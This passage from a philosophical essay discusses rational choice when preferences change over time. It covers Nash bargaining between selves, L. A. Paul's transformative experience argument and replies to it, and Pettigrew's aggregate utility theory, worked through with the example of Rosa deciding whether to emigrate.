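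Thoma (2017) argues in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* that the comparison with cooperation fails even for temptation. Two farmers can agree to help with each other's harvest. But if one farmer comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has finished harvesting his field for him unasked, he has promised nothing, and refusing to return the favour isn't irrational. If we think of a later self as a separate agent, it is in the same position, because it had no part in making the resolution. If we think of the two selves as one agent, that agent has changed its mind, and sticking to the resolution would be as strange as insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants help.

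Thoma argues against McClennen's claim that a later self should keep its side of a bargain with an earlier one. In Ainslie's account, selves cooperate to influence what comes next, so their cooperation doesn't depend on a debt to earlier selves. Thoma's argument is harder to avoid in Rosa's case, where a debt to her past self is nearly the only reason she could have to go home.

Present and future selves may fail to reach a settlement even when the conflict between them keeps returning. Holton describes Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever he is with. Everyone involved would be better off if he stayed with one of them. Yuri can know that his selves would gain from a settlement and still not know which woman to stay with.

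### Sums and products

Theories of fair bargaining try to answer that kind of question. Suppose someone's present self wants to spend their savings on travel, and their later self will want a house. If they can't agree, the money will dribble away, which is worth 0 to both. One rule picks the option with the highest sum of utilities. Another comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement:

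$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are the two selves' utilities if they reach an agreement, and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are their utilities if they don't.

| Option | Present self | Later self | Sum | Product | Sum, later self × 10 | Product, later self × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| House | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 101 | 100 |
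| Some of each | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 66 | 360 |

The sum of the two selves' utilities and their product, which Nash's rule uses, both favour some of each. If we multiply the later self's utilities by ten, the sum favours the house instead, but the product still favours some of each because every product grows by the same factor. So Nash's rule, unlike the sum, doesn't need a common scale for the two selves, which is a large advantage for a theory of changing preferences.

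Nash's rule needs a no-agreement point. If the present self could get 5.5 without an agreement, travel would give it a gain of 4.5, and some of each would give it a gain of only 0.5. The products would be 4.5 × 1 = 4.5 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, so of these three options the rule would now pick travel. When two people negotiate, either can walk away, and we can ask what each would then have, but it's less clear what walking away means for selves who never meet.

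Whether Rosa's present and later selves would reach a bargain depends on when they try. Today, without an agreement, she stays home, which is worth 5 to her present self and 3 to her later self. Leaving and returning is worth 6 and 5, so both selves gain. Her present self would refuse to settle abroad, which is worth only 4 to it, so the bargain is to leave and return. But once she is abroad, she settles if they have no agreement. Her later self values settling at 7 and returning at 5, so it has no reason to bargain.

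The rule also needs a settled list of bargainers. If we divide the later part of the saver's life into four selves who all want the house, the house scores 1 × 10⁴ = 10,000 and some of each scores 6 × 6⁴ = 7,776. The house now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. The outcome could therefore depend on whether we count selves by the year or by the decade.

Rosa can't list the selves who should take part in the bargain before she chooses. The 3 in her calculation is how a Rosa who had come to love life abroad would rate never having left. If she includes that self and then stays home, the bargain will have given weight to the wishes of a self who never exists. If she leaves that self out and then emigrates, she will have ignored the person who has to live with the result.

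## Choices that change the chooser

Rosa's table gives a utility for each outcome after some years abroad, and every method so far has relied on those numbers. But she may have no way of knowing them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that, before some choices, people cannot know how much they will value the result, so they cannot choose rationally in the usual way. Her main example is having a first child.

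### New experiences and new preferences

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) describes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches them what something is like and they couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be them, for instance by replacing their core preferences.

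An experience can change what someone knows without changing their priorities, or the reverse. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches you what it tastes like, but it is unlikely to change your priorities. By contrast, someone might have raised a child twenty years ago, put family first while the child was young, and since gone back to putting work first. If they have a second child, they know roughly what to expect, and they may also expect their priorities to change again.

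Paul thinks a first child usually transforms a parent in both ways. She compares the prospective parent to Mary, the neuroscientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour, but she has never seen any. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that, before leaving, Mary can't know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

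### From ignorance to irrationality

Paul applies this to someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like:

1. Before having a child, they can't know what it will be like for them.
2. They are choosing by what it will be like, so they can't assign a utility to having a child, even approximately.
3. Without that utility, they can't calculate an expected utility and compare it with that of remaining childless.
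4. Standard decision theory requires this comparison, so neither choice is rational.

Some decision rules don't use probabilities, but Paul thinks they don't help. The maximin rule, for example, picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad, so a prospective parent who uses it still has to know how bad the outcomes are. They might guess a utility correctly, but only by luck. The argument doesn't apply to someone who has a child because they need an heir, since they aren't choosing based on what parenthood will be like.

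The argument applies to far more than parenthood. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) points out that a first date has some chance of leading to a child. If nobody can assign a utility to having a child, nobody can calculate the expected utility of the date. Almost any decision could lead to some new experience, so almost no decision would be rational. Paul later narrowed the argument to high-stakes choices, but the utility of a new experience is just as unknown when the stakes are low.

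### Learning the value from other people

Dougherty and colleagues reject the second step, because knowing what an experience is like is different from knowing how good or bad it is. Most people don't know what torture is like, but they know enough to turn down a few dollars to undergo it. In another example, a funfair has a free "mystery closet" where visitors have an experience they have almost certainly never had before. Thousands of people have been inside, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary can't imagine what happens in the closet, but she has an excellent reason to go in.

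People can also learn an experience's value by watching others, or by comparing it with experiences they have already had. We can tell that a dog bounding along a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it's like to be a dog. Someone who hates salty food can predict that they won't like Vegemite. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence, though far from conclusive, about how much they would enjoy being a parent.

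Paul replies that you can't assign a utility to an outcome from knowing only that it is "delicious" or "disgusting", because you don't know how intense the experience will be. But other people can tell you about intensity too, by saying what they would give up to repeat or avoid an experience. A parent who says they would rather lose their job than repeat the first three months has told you something about how bad those months were.

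Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how to put this kind of evidence into the formula. Just as Rosa could split each state by whether her values shift, you can split it by which utility function, *u<sub>i</sub>*, will be yours:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s \sum_i P(s \text{ and } u_i \mid a)\,u_i(a,s)$$

Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin toss in which you get toast with Vegemite if it lands heads and lose £1 if it lands tails. Refusing is worth 0 and losing the pound is worth −1. From what you've heard, there is a 70% chance that you'll like the toast, which would make it worth 4, and a 30% chance that you'll hate it, which would make it worth −3. The bet is then worth 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.45, so you should take it, even though you don't yet know what Vegemite tastes like. The calculation assumes that the two possible utility functions share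 a common scale, which seems reasonable for toast.

It is harder to say where the 70% comes from when the evidence is poor. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to judge how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Stories from friends with children can be about as hard to turn into a probability. The difficulty doesn't come from the novelty of the experience, since toothpaste is familiar. Some theorists respond by using a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

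### Do people predict transformative experiences worse?

If Paul is right, one might expect people to be especially bad at predicting how they'll feel after a transformative experience. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, looked for this in existing psychological studies. In a typical study, some people predict how happy they'll be after an event, such as a football match or a medical diagnosis, and researchers compare their predictions with reports from people who have been through it. People tend to overestimate how much the event will affect them.

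Mathony and Messerli started from 84 studies in an earlier meta-analysis. They dropped those that asked about particular emotions instead of happiness, and those whose events weren't clearly either both epistemically and personally transformative or neither. This left 4 studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of non-transformative ones, with 4,104. They averaged the absolute size of the prediction errors in each group, giving larger studies more weight. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for the others.

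Mathony and Messerli's conclusion that their result falsifies Paul's main argument is too strong. One side of the comparison has only four studies, so a single unusual study could change the average a lot. Participants may also have based their predictions on how other people react instead of imagining the experience themselves, and Mathony and Messerli admit that their data can't exclude this. If participants did this, Paul could say that they predicted their happiness without knowing what the experience would be like.

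But that reply would help her critics, who claim that people can estimate the value of an experience they can't imagine. The errors were also fairly large in both groups. If errors of this size made it irrational to choose parenthood, they would make many ordinary choices irrational too.

### Choosing for oneself

Paul has another objection to relying on other people's reports. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that having a child would make her miserable, but has one because the evidence suggests that it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, because Anne seems to be ignoring her own feelings. (The evidence is mixed, and Paul reads much of it as suggesting lower life satisfaction among parents with children at home.) Paul (2019) also notes that a woman can be told she'll be happier as a mother and still not know what being a mother will be like.

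Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has learned something about how well parenthood would satisfy her own preferences and has changed her mind, so they don't find her bizarre. This seems right, but she should combine the evidence about parents in general with her lifelong dread of parenthood, which is evidence about how she in particular would find it.

In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul makes the objection in terms of authenticity. She thinks we want to choose "in a way that is true to ourselves", by assessing our preferences from our own point of view. She compares someone who chooses by statistics to someone who follows a moral code they don't accept or the customs of a group whose values they don't share.

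Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails. Someone who obeys a moral code they don't accept replaces their own values with the code's, whereas someone who reads a survey of parents is trying to find out what their own utilities will be. Suppose 70% of the parents in the survey valued parenthood highly, so you become 70% confident that you would too. If you then learn that these parents have completely different tastes from yours in everything else, you'll stop relying on the survey, which shows that you were using the parents as evidence about yourself rather than deferring to the majority.

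Paul can avoid this reply by setting a stricter standard for authentic choice. According to Mathony and Messerli, she thinks an authentic choice requires knowing the options through experience or imagination. On that definition, no survey can make a choice authentic. But then it's unclear why authenticity should matter so much. Rosa would lose something if she moved abroad without being able to picture her life there, but if the evidence about her was good, the choice would still be hers and still be reasonable.

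### The value of finding out

Paul's own solution is to ask how much you want to discover what parenthood is like and who you'll become, instead of how good it will be. She calls this the revelatory value of the choice. For example, you can want to know what durian tastes like whether or not you expect to like it. According to a review of *Transformative Experience*, on this approach someone thinking of going to war should ask whether they want to discover what it is like to be a soldier.

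This gets around the missing utility, because you can value a discovery without knowing what you'll discover. It works well for durian, where a bad taste lasts a few minutes, but for larger choices it leaves out most of what matters. *Choosing to be changed* objects that choosing only by revelation overlooks moral reasons and a person's practical identity. A pacifist may be very curious about combat, but enlisting out of curiosity would betray what they care about most.

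The proposal also seems to fail Paul's own test of authenticity. If an authentic choice requires you to imagine the life you are choosing, curiosity about that life can't make up for being unable to imagine it. Mathony and Messerli note that deciding whether to discover something doesn't involve imagining what it's like. Paul could reply that admitting your ignorance is more honest than pretending to know what the life will be like. That is true, but someone who relies on a survey also admits their ignorance, and has done something to reduce it.

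Curiosity may not even be a reason to choose one option over the other. Someone who has a child discovers what being a parent is like, but never discovers what it's like to grow old without a child. Anyone choosing out of curiosity has to decide which life they would rather know about, which is hard without some idea of which would be better.

### Deciding without the missing value

People might be able to decide rationally whether to become parents even if they can't estimate what parenthood will be like. They want things besides experiences, such as to keep a promise or do some good in the world, and they can value these without knowing how they will feel. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) raise this objection to Paul in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*. The objection is weaker the more the decision depends on the experience.

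Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, work this out for a woman, also called Mary, who is deciding whether to have a child. She considers her partner's wishes, the cost and what parenthood will be like, and gives each a weight. For each criterion, she scores both options from 0 to 1, so that the two scores add up to 1.

| Criterion | Weight | Having a child | Remaining childless |
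|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's wishes | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What it will be like | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |
| Total without the unknown scores | | 0.575 | 0.175 |

If the experience counted entirely against having a child, remaining childless would gain 0.25 and reach 0.425. That is still less than the 0.575 for having a child, so Mary can choose to have one without knowing what it will be like. In general, the missing score can't change the decision if its weight is no larger than the gap between the other totals. Here the weight is 0.25 and the gap is 0.40.

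If the cost counted entirely against having a child, the totals would be 0.40 and 0.35, a gap of only 0.05, and the decision would depend on the unknown. If the experience had a weight above 0.5, it could always reverse the decision, even if everything else favoured one option.

Reuter and Messerli asked 53 people without children to rate the importance of six criteria for deciding whether to have a child. On average, what parenthood would feel like received 17% of the total weight, compared with 20% for discussing the decision with their partner and 19% for external factors such as cost. Reuter and Messerli hadn't asked which option each criterion favoured, so they assumed that each of the other five counted entirely for or entirely against having a child, and went through every combination. The unknown experience made no difference to the decision in about 65% of the combinations.

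These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If someone rates six criteria as equally important, each gets about 17% of the total weight, so a longer list would have given the experience a smaller share. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* raises a different worry. People often give more weight to criteria they can assess, so participants may have given the experience a low weight because they couldn't tell what it would be like, not because they thought it unimportant.

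Paul replies that the experience could be so good or so bad that it swamps everything else. The scoring system rules this out by assuming that every score lies between 0 and 1. Without those limits, the experience reverses Mary's decision once it favours childlessness by more than 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. Nobody can rule that out completely, since some parents go through terrible depression. But Mary needs only a rough idea of how likely it is, and other parents can help her estimate it. *Rational transformative decision-making* suggests that people who want a transformative outcome can also learn about the risk of swamping from their own earlier decisions.

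### Drifting and aspiring

All these arguments assume a person who faces two options and picks one. In her 2006 paper on big decisions, Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished this from other ways people's lives change. She called it *opting* when someone knowingly makes a transformative choice that they can't undo, and goes on thinking about the life they turned down. In *converting*, a person changes suddenly and dramatically, often feeling they had no alternative, as in some religious conversions. In *drifting*, they take one small step after another and only later see that their life has changed direction.

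Rosa might drift abroad without ever deciding to emigrate. She could take a three-month posting, extend it twice, rent a flat and meet someone. These small steps let her learn what life abroad is like before she commits herself, which deals with part of Paul's problem. But her preferences may change along the way, so by the time she knows enough to decide, she may no longer be judging by the values she started with.

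The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can also change their values gradually and on purpose. For example, someone might take a music class in the hope of coming to love classical music. They don't yet fully appreciate its value, but they sense that there is something to appreciate and that they are missing it. Callard says such a person acts on a *proleptic* reason, which rests partly on what appeals to them now and partly on a value they hope to understand better later.

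Callard's account seems to describe many big changes better than one based on a single calculated decision. Many parents spend years becoming people who want a child, and they keep learning to value parenthood after the birth. Callard's account also explains authenticity better than curiosity does, because aspiring students work towards values they already want to make their own. But a recruit to a cult may also sense that its members understand something important and work hard to share their outlook. Proleptic reasons explain how someone can sensibly pursue a value they don't yet hold, but not how they can tell which values are worth pursuing.

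These reasons also don't help someone who doesn't want to change. Rosa may want the job abroad without aspiring to care less about her family. She may regard that change in her priorities as a side effect, or even a drawback.

### When nothing is unknown

Paul's cases combine ignorance with a change of preferences, and Dougherty and colleagues argue that we should keep these problems apart. Testimony can help with ignorance, but it doesn't remove the conflict between old and new preferences. In Paul's example of choosing whether to become a vampire, a vegetarian neighbour with an interest in Buddhism is bitten against her will and now says she loves being a vampire. Even if her report is a completely accurate account of how much a vampire values being one, your present self may find that horrifying.

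Pettigrew removes the ignorance altogether by imagining that he is deciding whether to adopt a child and knows exactly what will follow. He now values time with friends more than time with family, but adopting would reverse that, so like Rosa he'll approve of whichever choice he makes. Even with this knowledge, he still has to decide how much weight to give each set of preferences.

Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. His prediction had been correct, so better information about parenthood wouldn't have settled whether he should act on the preferences he had before the child or the ones he would have afterward.

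## Which preferences should count: present, future or a weighted average

The man who feared becoming a boring father acts on his present preferences, and the case for using only those preferences starts from that fact.

### Present preferences only

According to the simplest form of the present-aim theory, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons*, a person has most reason to do whatever will best fulfil their present desires. Other versions use the desires the person would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly, or leave out desires that are irrational in themselves. Present desires can be about the future, so the theory doesn't imply that people should live for the moment. If Rosa cares today whether her later self will be content, that concern counts, but if she doesn't care, the simplest version gives her no reason to take her later wishes into account.

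Parfit argues for the theory by attacking a rival, which says that a person should do what is best for themselves over their whole life. The rival allows Rosa to favour herself over other people, but not to favour today over next year. Parfit asks why her reasons should depend on who she is but not on when she is choosing. It isn't enough to answer that next year's pain will hurt as much as today's, because a stranger's pain also hurts as much as Rosa's, and the rival allows her to ignore it. A defender of the rival therefore needs another reason why Rosa must care equally about every part of her life.

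*Time-slice rationality* (Hedden, 2015) takes a similar view of rationality in general. Hedden argues that, when we judge whether someone is rational, their relation to themselves tomorrow isn't importantly different from their relation to another person. He appeals partly to puzzles about personal identity. If a machine turned Rosa into two exact copies, for instance, philosophers would disagree about which, if either, was Rosa, but we could presumably still tell whether each copy's beliefs were reasonable. He also relies on a moderate form of internalism, roughly the idea that what it's rational for someone to think depends on what is in their mind.

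Hedden discusses principles about belief. He drops the rule that people should defer to the beliefs they expect to have later, and tells them instead to defer to anyone they take to be an expert. This loses little, because a later self usually knows more and so often counts as an expert. The parallel rule for preferences is less clear. Unless some preferences are correct, nobody is an expert on what to want, and Rosa would have no reason to defer to her later self.

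Pettigrew objects that a person who decides using only their present preferences makes their present self a tyrant. Such a person could never choose to adopt new values unless doing so served their old ones.

### Glad either way, or sorry either way

This objection is strongest when the present self has little to lose and the later self has a lot to gain. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives an example about adopting a child, with all the utilities on one scale.

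| | Remaining child-free | Becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 12 | 8 |
| Later, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| Later, if he doesn't | 12 | 8 |

A man deciding whether to adopt a child should remain child-free according to his present preferences, which favor that option by 12 to 8. But if he adopts, his preferences will change and he'll be glad he did, by 128 to 4.

People often decide to do something because they'll be glad they did it. That can be a good reason to go for a run, but the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that it isn't good reasoning in general. Pettigrew adapts one of her examples. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the danger will have passed. If she doesn't wait, she'll love the child she has and won't wish for a different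 one, so she'll be glad she went ahead, but hardly anyone would think this a good reason to do so.

Deborah would also love the child she had if she waited. Like Rosa, she'll be glad whatever she does, so her future gladness can't help her choose. Our unease about her case may come from the child's illness rather than from her own interests, but the man deciding about adoption has the same problem without any illness, since he'll also be glad if he remains child-free.

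Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has had a novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so the finished book would meet her present standards but not her new ones, and she would regret having written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

| | Writing the novel | Not writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 5 |
| Later, if she writes it | 3 | 6 |
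| Later, if she doesn't | 8 | 5 |

Her present preferences tell her to write. A rule that she should only do what she'll be glad of excludes both options.

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. He concludes that prudence depends on how you would feel about each life while leading it, and not on how you would feel about a life you never lead. On this view, Cheragh should compare the 3 she'd give her life as a novelist with the 5 she'd give her life without the novel. So she should not write the novel, and should put up with some regret.

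A second adoption case in Pettigrew's 2022 paper supports Bykvist. The person in this case values being a parent at 128 and being child-free at 120. If they don't adopt, these values won't change. If they do, they'll value parenthood at only 12 and being child-free at 8. They always rank parenthood higher, whether or not they adopt, so any rule based only on rankings recommends adopting. But adopting would leave them with a life they value at 12 instead of one they value at 120. It seems better to remain child-free and slightly regret it.

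### The aggregate utility theory

Pettigrew's own theory gives weight both to what people want when they choose and to how they'll feel about the life they get. He treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and possible future selves. The present self makes the decision on behalf of the group, and it scores each outcome by a weighted average of the members' utilities, called the aggregate utility. The value of an act is its expected aggregate utility:

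$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a,s)$$

Each state *s* now describes how the agent's preferences develop as well as what happens in the world. *U<sub>s,i</sub>* is the utility function of the self at time *i* in that state, and *α<sub>s,i</sub>* is that self's weight. Within each state, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the present self gets all the weight, the formula reduces to expected utility calculated with present preferences.

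Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities but uses only the present self's probabilities, because all the selves want their beliefs to be true but may want different outcomes.

To apply the formula to Rosa, we must assume that her utilities at different times share a scale. Her present self gets weight *α*, her later self gets 1 − *α*, and her past selves get none. Emigrating is worth 4 to her present self and 7 to her later one, so its aggregate value is 4*α* + 7(1 − *α*) = 7 − 3*α*. If she stays, her values won't change, so both selves value staying at 5. She should therefore emigrate if *α* is below 2/3 and stay if it is above.

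Pettigrew doesn't count the 3 in Rosa's table, her later rating of never having left, because the self who would assign it doesn't exist if Rosa stays. He averages separately within each possible future, so he doesn't have to decide which selves should take part in a bargain.

The other cases also depend on the weights, though some depend on them much less.

| Case | Value of the option that changes the chooser | Value of the other option | The change is better if *α* is |
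|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa emigrates | 7 − 3*α* | 5 | below 0.67 |
| Cheragh writes her novel | 3 + 5*α* | 5 | above 0.40 |
| Adopting, and loving it | 128 − 120*α* | 12 | below 0.97 |
| Adopting, and valuing life much less | 12 + 116*α* | 120 | above 0.93 |

In his 2022 paper, Pettigrew gives the present self three quarters of the weight. Adoption then scores higher in the happy case, 38 to 12, and lower in the unhappy case, 99 to 120.

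### Why average, and why average utilities

The selves could vote, but a vote ignores how much each of them cares. Suppose three selves value one career at 10, 4 and 7, and another at 1, 5 and 3. The first career wins by two votes to one, and its average is higher, at 7 against 3. If the values are instead 5, 1 and 6 for the first career and 4, 10 and 4 for the second, the first still wins the vote, but the second has the higher average, at 6 against 4. Pettigrew thinks that anyone who knows how strong these preferences are should use that information.

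The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method that uses only rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, keep any one member from dictating the result, and rank each pair of options based only on how members rank those two.

The selves could also average their expected utilities instead of their utilities for particular outcomes. Pettigrew rejects this because people can agree on an act for conflicting reasons. In one of his examples, Maura and Noni are considering seeing a film called *Washington*. Maura is 75% sure that it's about the president, which would be worth 3 to her. A political drama set in the city would be worth −5. Noni's tastes are the reverse, and she is 75% sure that it's the drama. Each expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying home. But whichever film it is, one of them will get 3 and the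 other −5, an average of −1. If they count equally and average their utilities for each possible film, they should stay home.

The example also causes trouble for Pettigrew. If Maura and Noni describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", both value it at 1, so the average is 1 and they should go. The advice therefore depends on how much detail they include. He shows that the same problem can arise for one person whose beliefs and tastes will both change. He answers that the description of an outcome must include everything that any of the selves will ever care about, so that no further detail would alter their utilities. This removes the ambiguity, but it is a demanding requirement for Rosa, who may not know what she'll come to care about.

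Pettigrew's argument for averaging assumes that a compromise should be no further from the group members' views than it has to be. Suppose three people value an evening at the cinema and an evening of darts at (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3). Then (6, 1) would be a silly compromise, because (6, 4) is closer to all three views. If we plot the views as points on a plane, their possible weighted averages fill the triangle between them. For every point outside the triangle, some point inside it is closer to all three views, but moving away from a point inside the triangle always increases the distance to at least one view.

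This proof uses ordinary straight-line distance. Pettigrew derives that measure from several conditions, one of which is that two people don't move further apart by forming the same opinion about something new. With other measures the result can fail. If we measure distance by adding up the differences in each coordinate, (1, 0) is at distance 1 from both (0, 0) and (1, 1). No point is closer to both, yet (1, 0) isn't an average of them. The case for averaging is therefore no stronger than the case for straight-line distance, and it doesn't determine the weights.

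### Comparing one self with another

The calculation for Rosa assumed a common scale, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose her present self has a weight of 0.7, so that emigrating is worth 4.9 and staying 5. If we add 2 to all of her later self's utilities, that self still ranks everything the same way. But emigrating is now worth 5.5, while staying is still worth 5, because that later self exists only if she emigrates. So Rosa needs to know both the zero point and the unit size of her later self's scale.

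Pettigrew considers several ways to match the utility scales of present and later selves. One draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who suggested that an observer could compare people by imagining being each of them. Rosa would ask whether she would rather be her present self with one outcome or her later self with another. However, someone whose values will change a lot may be unable to imagine their later self well enough to do this, as L. A. Paul argues about future parents.

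A simpler rule assigns utility 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Pettigrew objects that a man with a dark imagination could then raise his utility for lemon ice cream by thinking up worse tortures. Each worse torture becomes the new 0, which moves the ice cream closer to 1.

One could also look for things that a person values equally before and after the change. Aneri, the police recruit, cannot use chocolate ice cream for this, even if she seems to like it as much as ever. Every complete outcome in which she eats it also includes her job, and she now values being a police officer more. At most, she can say that chocolate is still better than vanilla by the same amount, which fixes the size of the units on her utility scale but not the zero.

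Pettigrew's own method compares changes in utility over time with differences in utility today. Rosa might judge that her utility for settling abroad will rise by as much as the gap between her current utilities for two outcomes. If that gap is 3, her utility for settling rises from 4 to 7. A second such judgement, about another outcome, fixes the rest of her later scale.

This may be as good a method as any, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that utilities at different times are comparable at all, since saying that Rosa's utility will rise by 3 already compares them. The better reply is probably that people often make these comparisons with some success, as when someone says they don't enjoy parties as much as they used to. Those judgements rely on memory, though, and Rosa has to make hers in advance. She can ask people who have emigrated how much their feelings changed, but a rough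 answer won't help if her decision is as close as 4.9 against 5.

### How much weight for the past?

Many philosophers think past preferences should not count. Richard Hare, who had wanted to be an engine driver as a small boy, imagined getting an offer to drive trains just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. He asked whether his old ambition should affect his choice. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision even partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

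Pettigrew disagrees, at least when a past self has made sacrifices. His character Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, staying in to practise and study while her friends went out. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place, which she earned through her years of studying. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. Pettigrew thinks Blandine should likewise give some weight to the wishes of the past selves whose efforts she benefits from.

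Only real sacrifices create obligations, because otherwise people could put others in their debt by doing unwanted favours. Teaching Roshni was a sacrifice if her grandmother did it so that Roshni could choose to go to university, but an investment if she did it to get her to go. This distinction weakens the argument, because if Blandine's earlier selves studied so that she could choose freely, it's odd that she should owe them a choice that reflects their wishes. The comparison with Roshni is also imperfect, since her grandmother never stopped wanting her to go to university, whereas Blandine has changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves kept its values for as long as it existed, but that will convince only those who take the talk of several selves literally.

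### Distant selves and unfamiliar ones

Pettigrew follows Parfit's idea that people may care more about the future selves to whom they are more closely connected. Shared memories, beliefs and experiences can connect selves, but these connections usually fade with time, so distant selves tend to get less weight. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires equal weights. Someone who had to count a barely recognisable self fifty years away as much as their present one might feel alienated from their own decisions.

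Equal weights can also favour learning to like a bad situation over improving it. Suppose someone can either reform an oppressive society or learn to like it. If they reform it, their past, present and future selves all value the result at 4. If they learn to like it, their past and present selves value it at 2, but their future self values it at 9. The average is 4 for reforming and about 4.3 for adapting, so with equal weights they should adapt, a conclusion Pettigrew finds monstrous.

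One remedy is to ignore any self whose values are immoral. But that doesn't help with milder cases, such as a person who sells out by abandoning ideals that are hard to satisfy. Pettigrew therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are less like one's present values, comparing only the values that bear on the decision. If the adapted self has a weight of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.4, adapting is worth 3.4, less than reform.

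This remedy brings back some of the bias towards the present that Pettigrew wanted to avoid. The more an option would change Rosa, the less weight the changed Rosa gets, and the more the decision depends on her present values. Those values can still be outweighed, as the happy adoption case shows, but they have an advantage whether or not they are good.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, varies Pettigrew's example of Fernando's pension. In the published book, Fernando wants the money to go to charity but will later prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money to charity now. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would like the portraits now but will prefer charity later. If she gives more weight to selves that are more similar to her present one, she should commit the money to the portraits.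 Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better.

The formula allows Fernanda to do so. Burri's main criticism is that the weights can be almost anything, so the theory can justify almost any choice in these cases and will disappoint someone who hopes to learn from it what to do. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

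Pettigrew constrains the weights somewhat more in his 2022 paper. A person must give every self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, and may have to give more to a self that the decision will affect disproportionately. Giving less weight to a self that feels alien is allowed but not required. These rules exclude extreme weights that let either the present or the future self decide everything. But they don't determine whether Rosa should give her present self a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, and her decision depends on that.

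Pettigrew admits that another problem arises when one possible life contains more selves than another. Because the weights add up to 1, extra years can lower the average even if the person would value their life highly during those years.

### Weights that move with time

If the self who is choosing always gets the most weight, the weights shift as time passes. Suppose Rosa gives 0.6 to whichever self is choosing and 0.4 to the other, and compares settling abroad with returning.

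| When she calculates | Settling abroad | Returning |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6 |
| After two years | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4 |

Today her best plan is to leave and come back, but in two years she'll prefer to settle there. If she foresees this, she'll still leave, because today she values leaving and settling at 5.2 and never leaving at 5. But she would prefer to sign a contract that forced her to return. So the theory reduces the conflict between her present and future selves but doesn't remove it.

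The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised a related objection in 2018 to weights based on psychological connection. Rosa will still remember many passing thoughts a minute from now but will have forgotten them in an hour. A year from now, those thoughts will already be forgotten, so one more hour will make almost no difference. Her connection to later selves therefore falls steeply at first and then levels off, and weights based on it produce the same reversals as hyperbolic discounting.

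Ahmed thinks such weights are irrational because a person whose preferences reverse can lose something and gain nothing in return. In Pettigrew's illustration, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning you pay a little to get *Hamilton* instead of *In the Heights*. By the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*, so you pay again to swap, and end up with a ticket you could have had for free.

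Pettigrew accepts that this can happen but denies that it makes anyone irrational, because you have no reason to expect that particular pair of offers. Preferring *In the Heights* all day would have saved you money, but in other decisions that preference would have served your actual morning self worse. This is a fair answer about theatre tickets, but it is less reassuring for Rosa, whose reversal requires only the ordinary choice of whether to come home.

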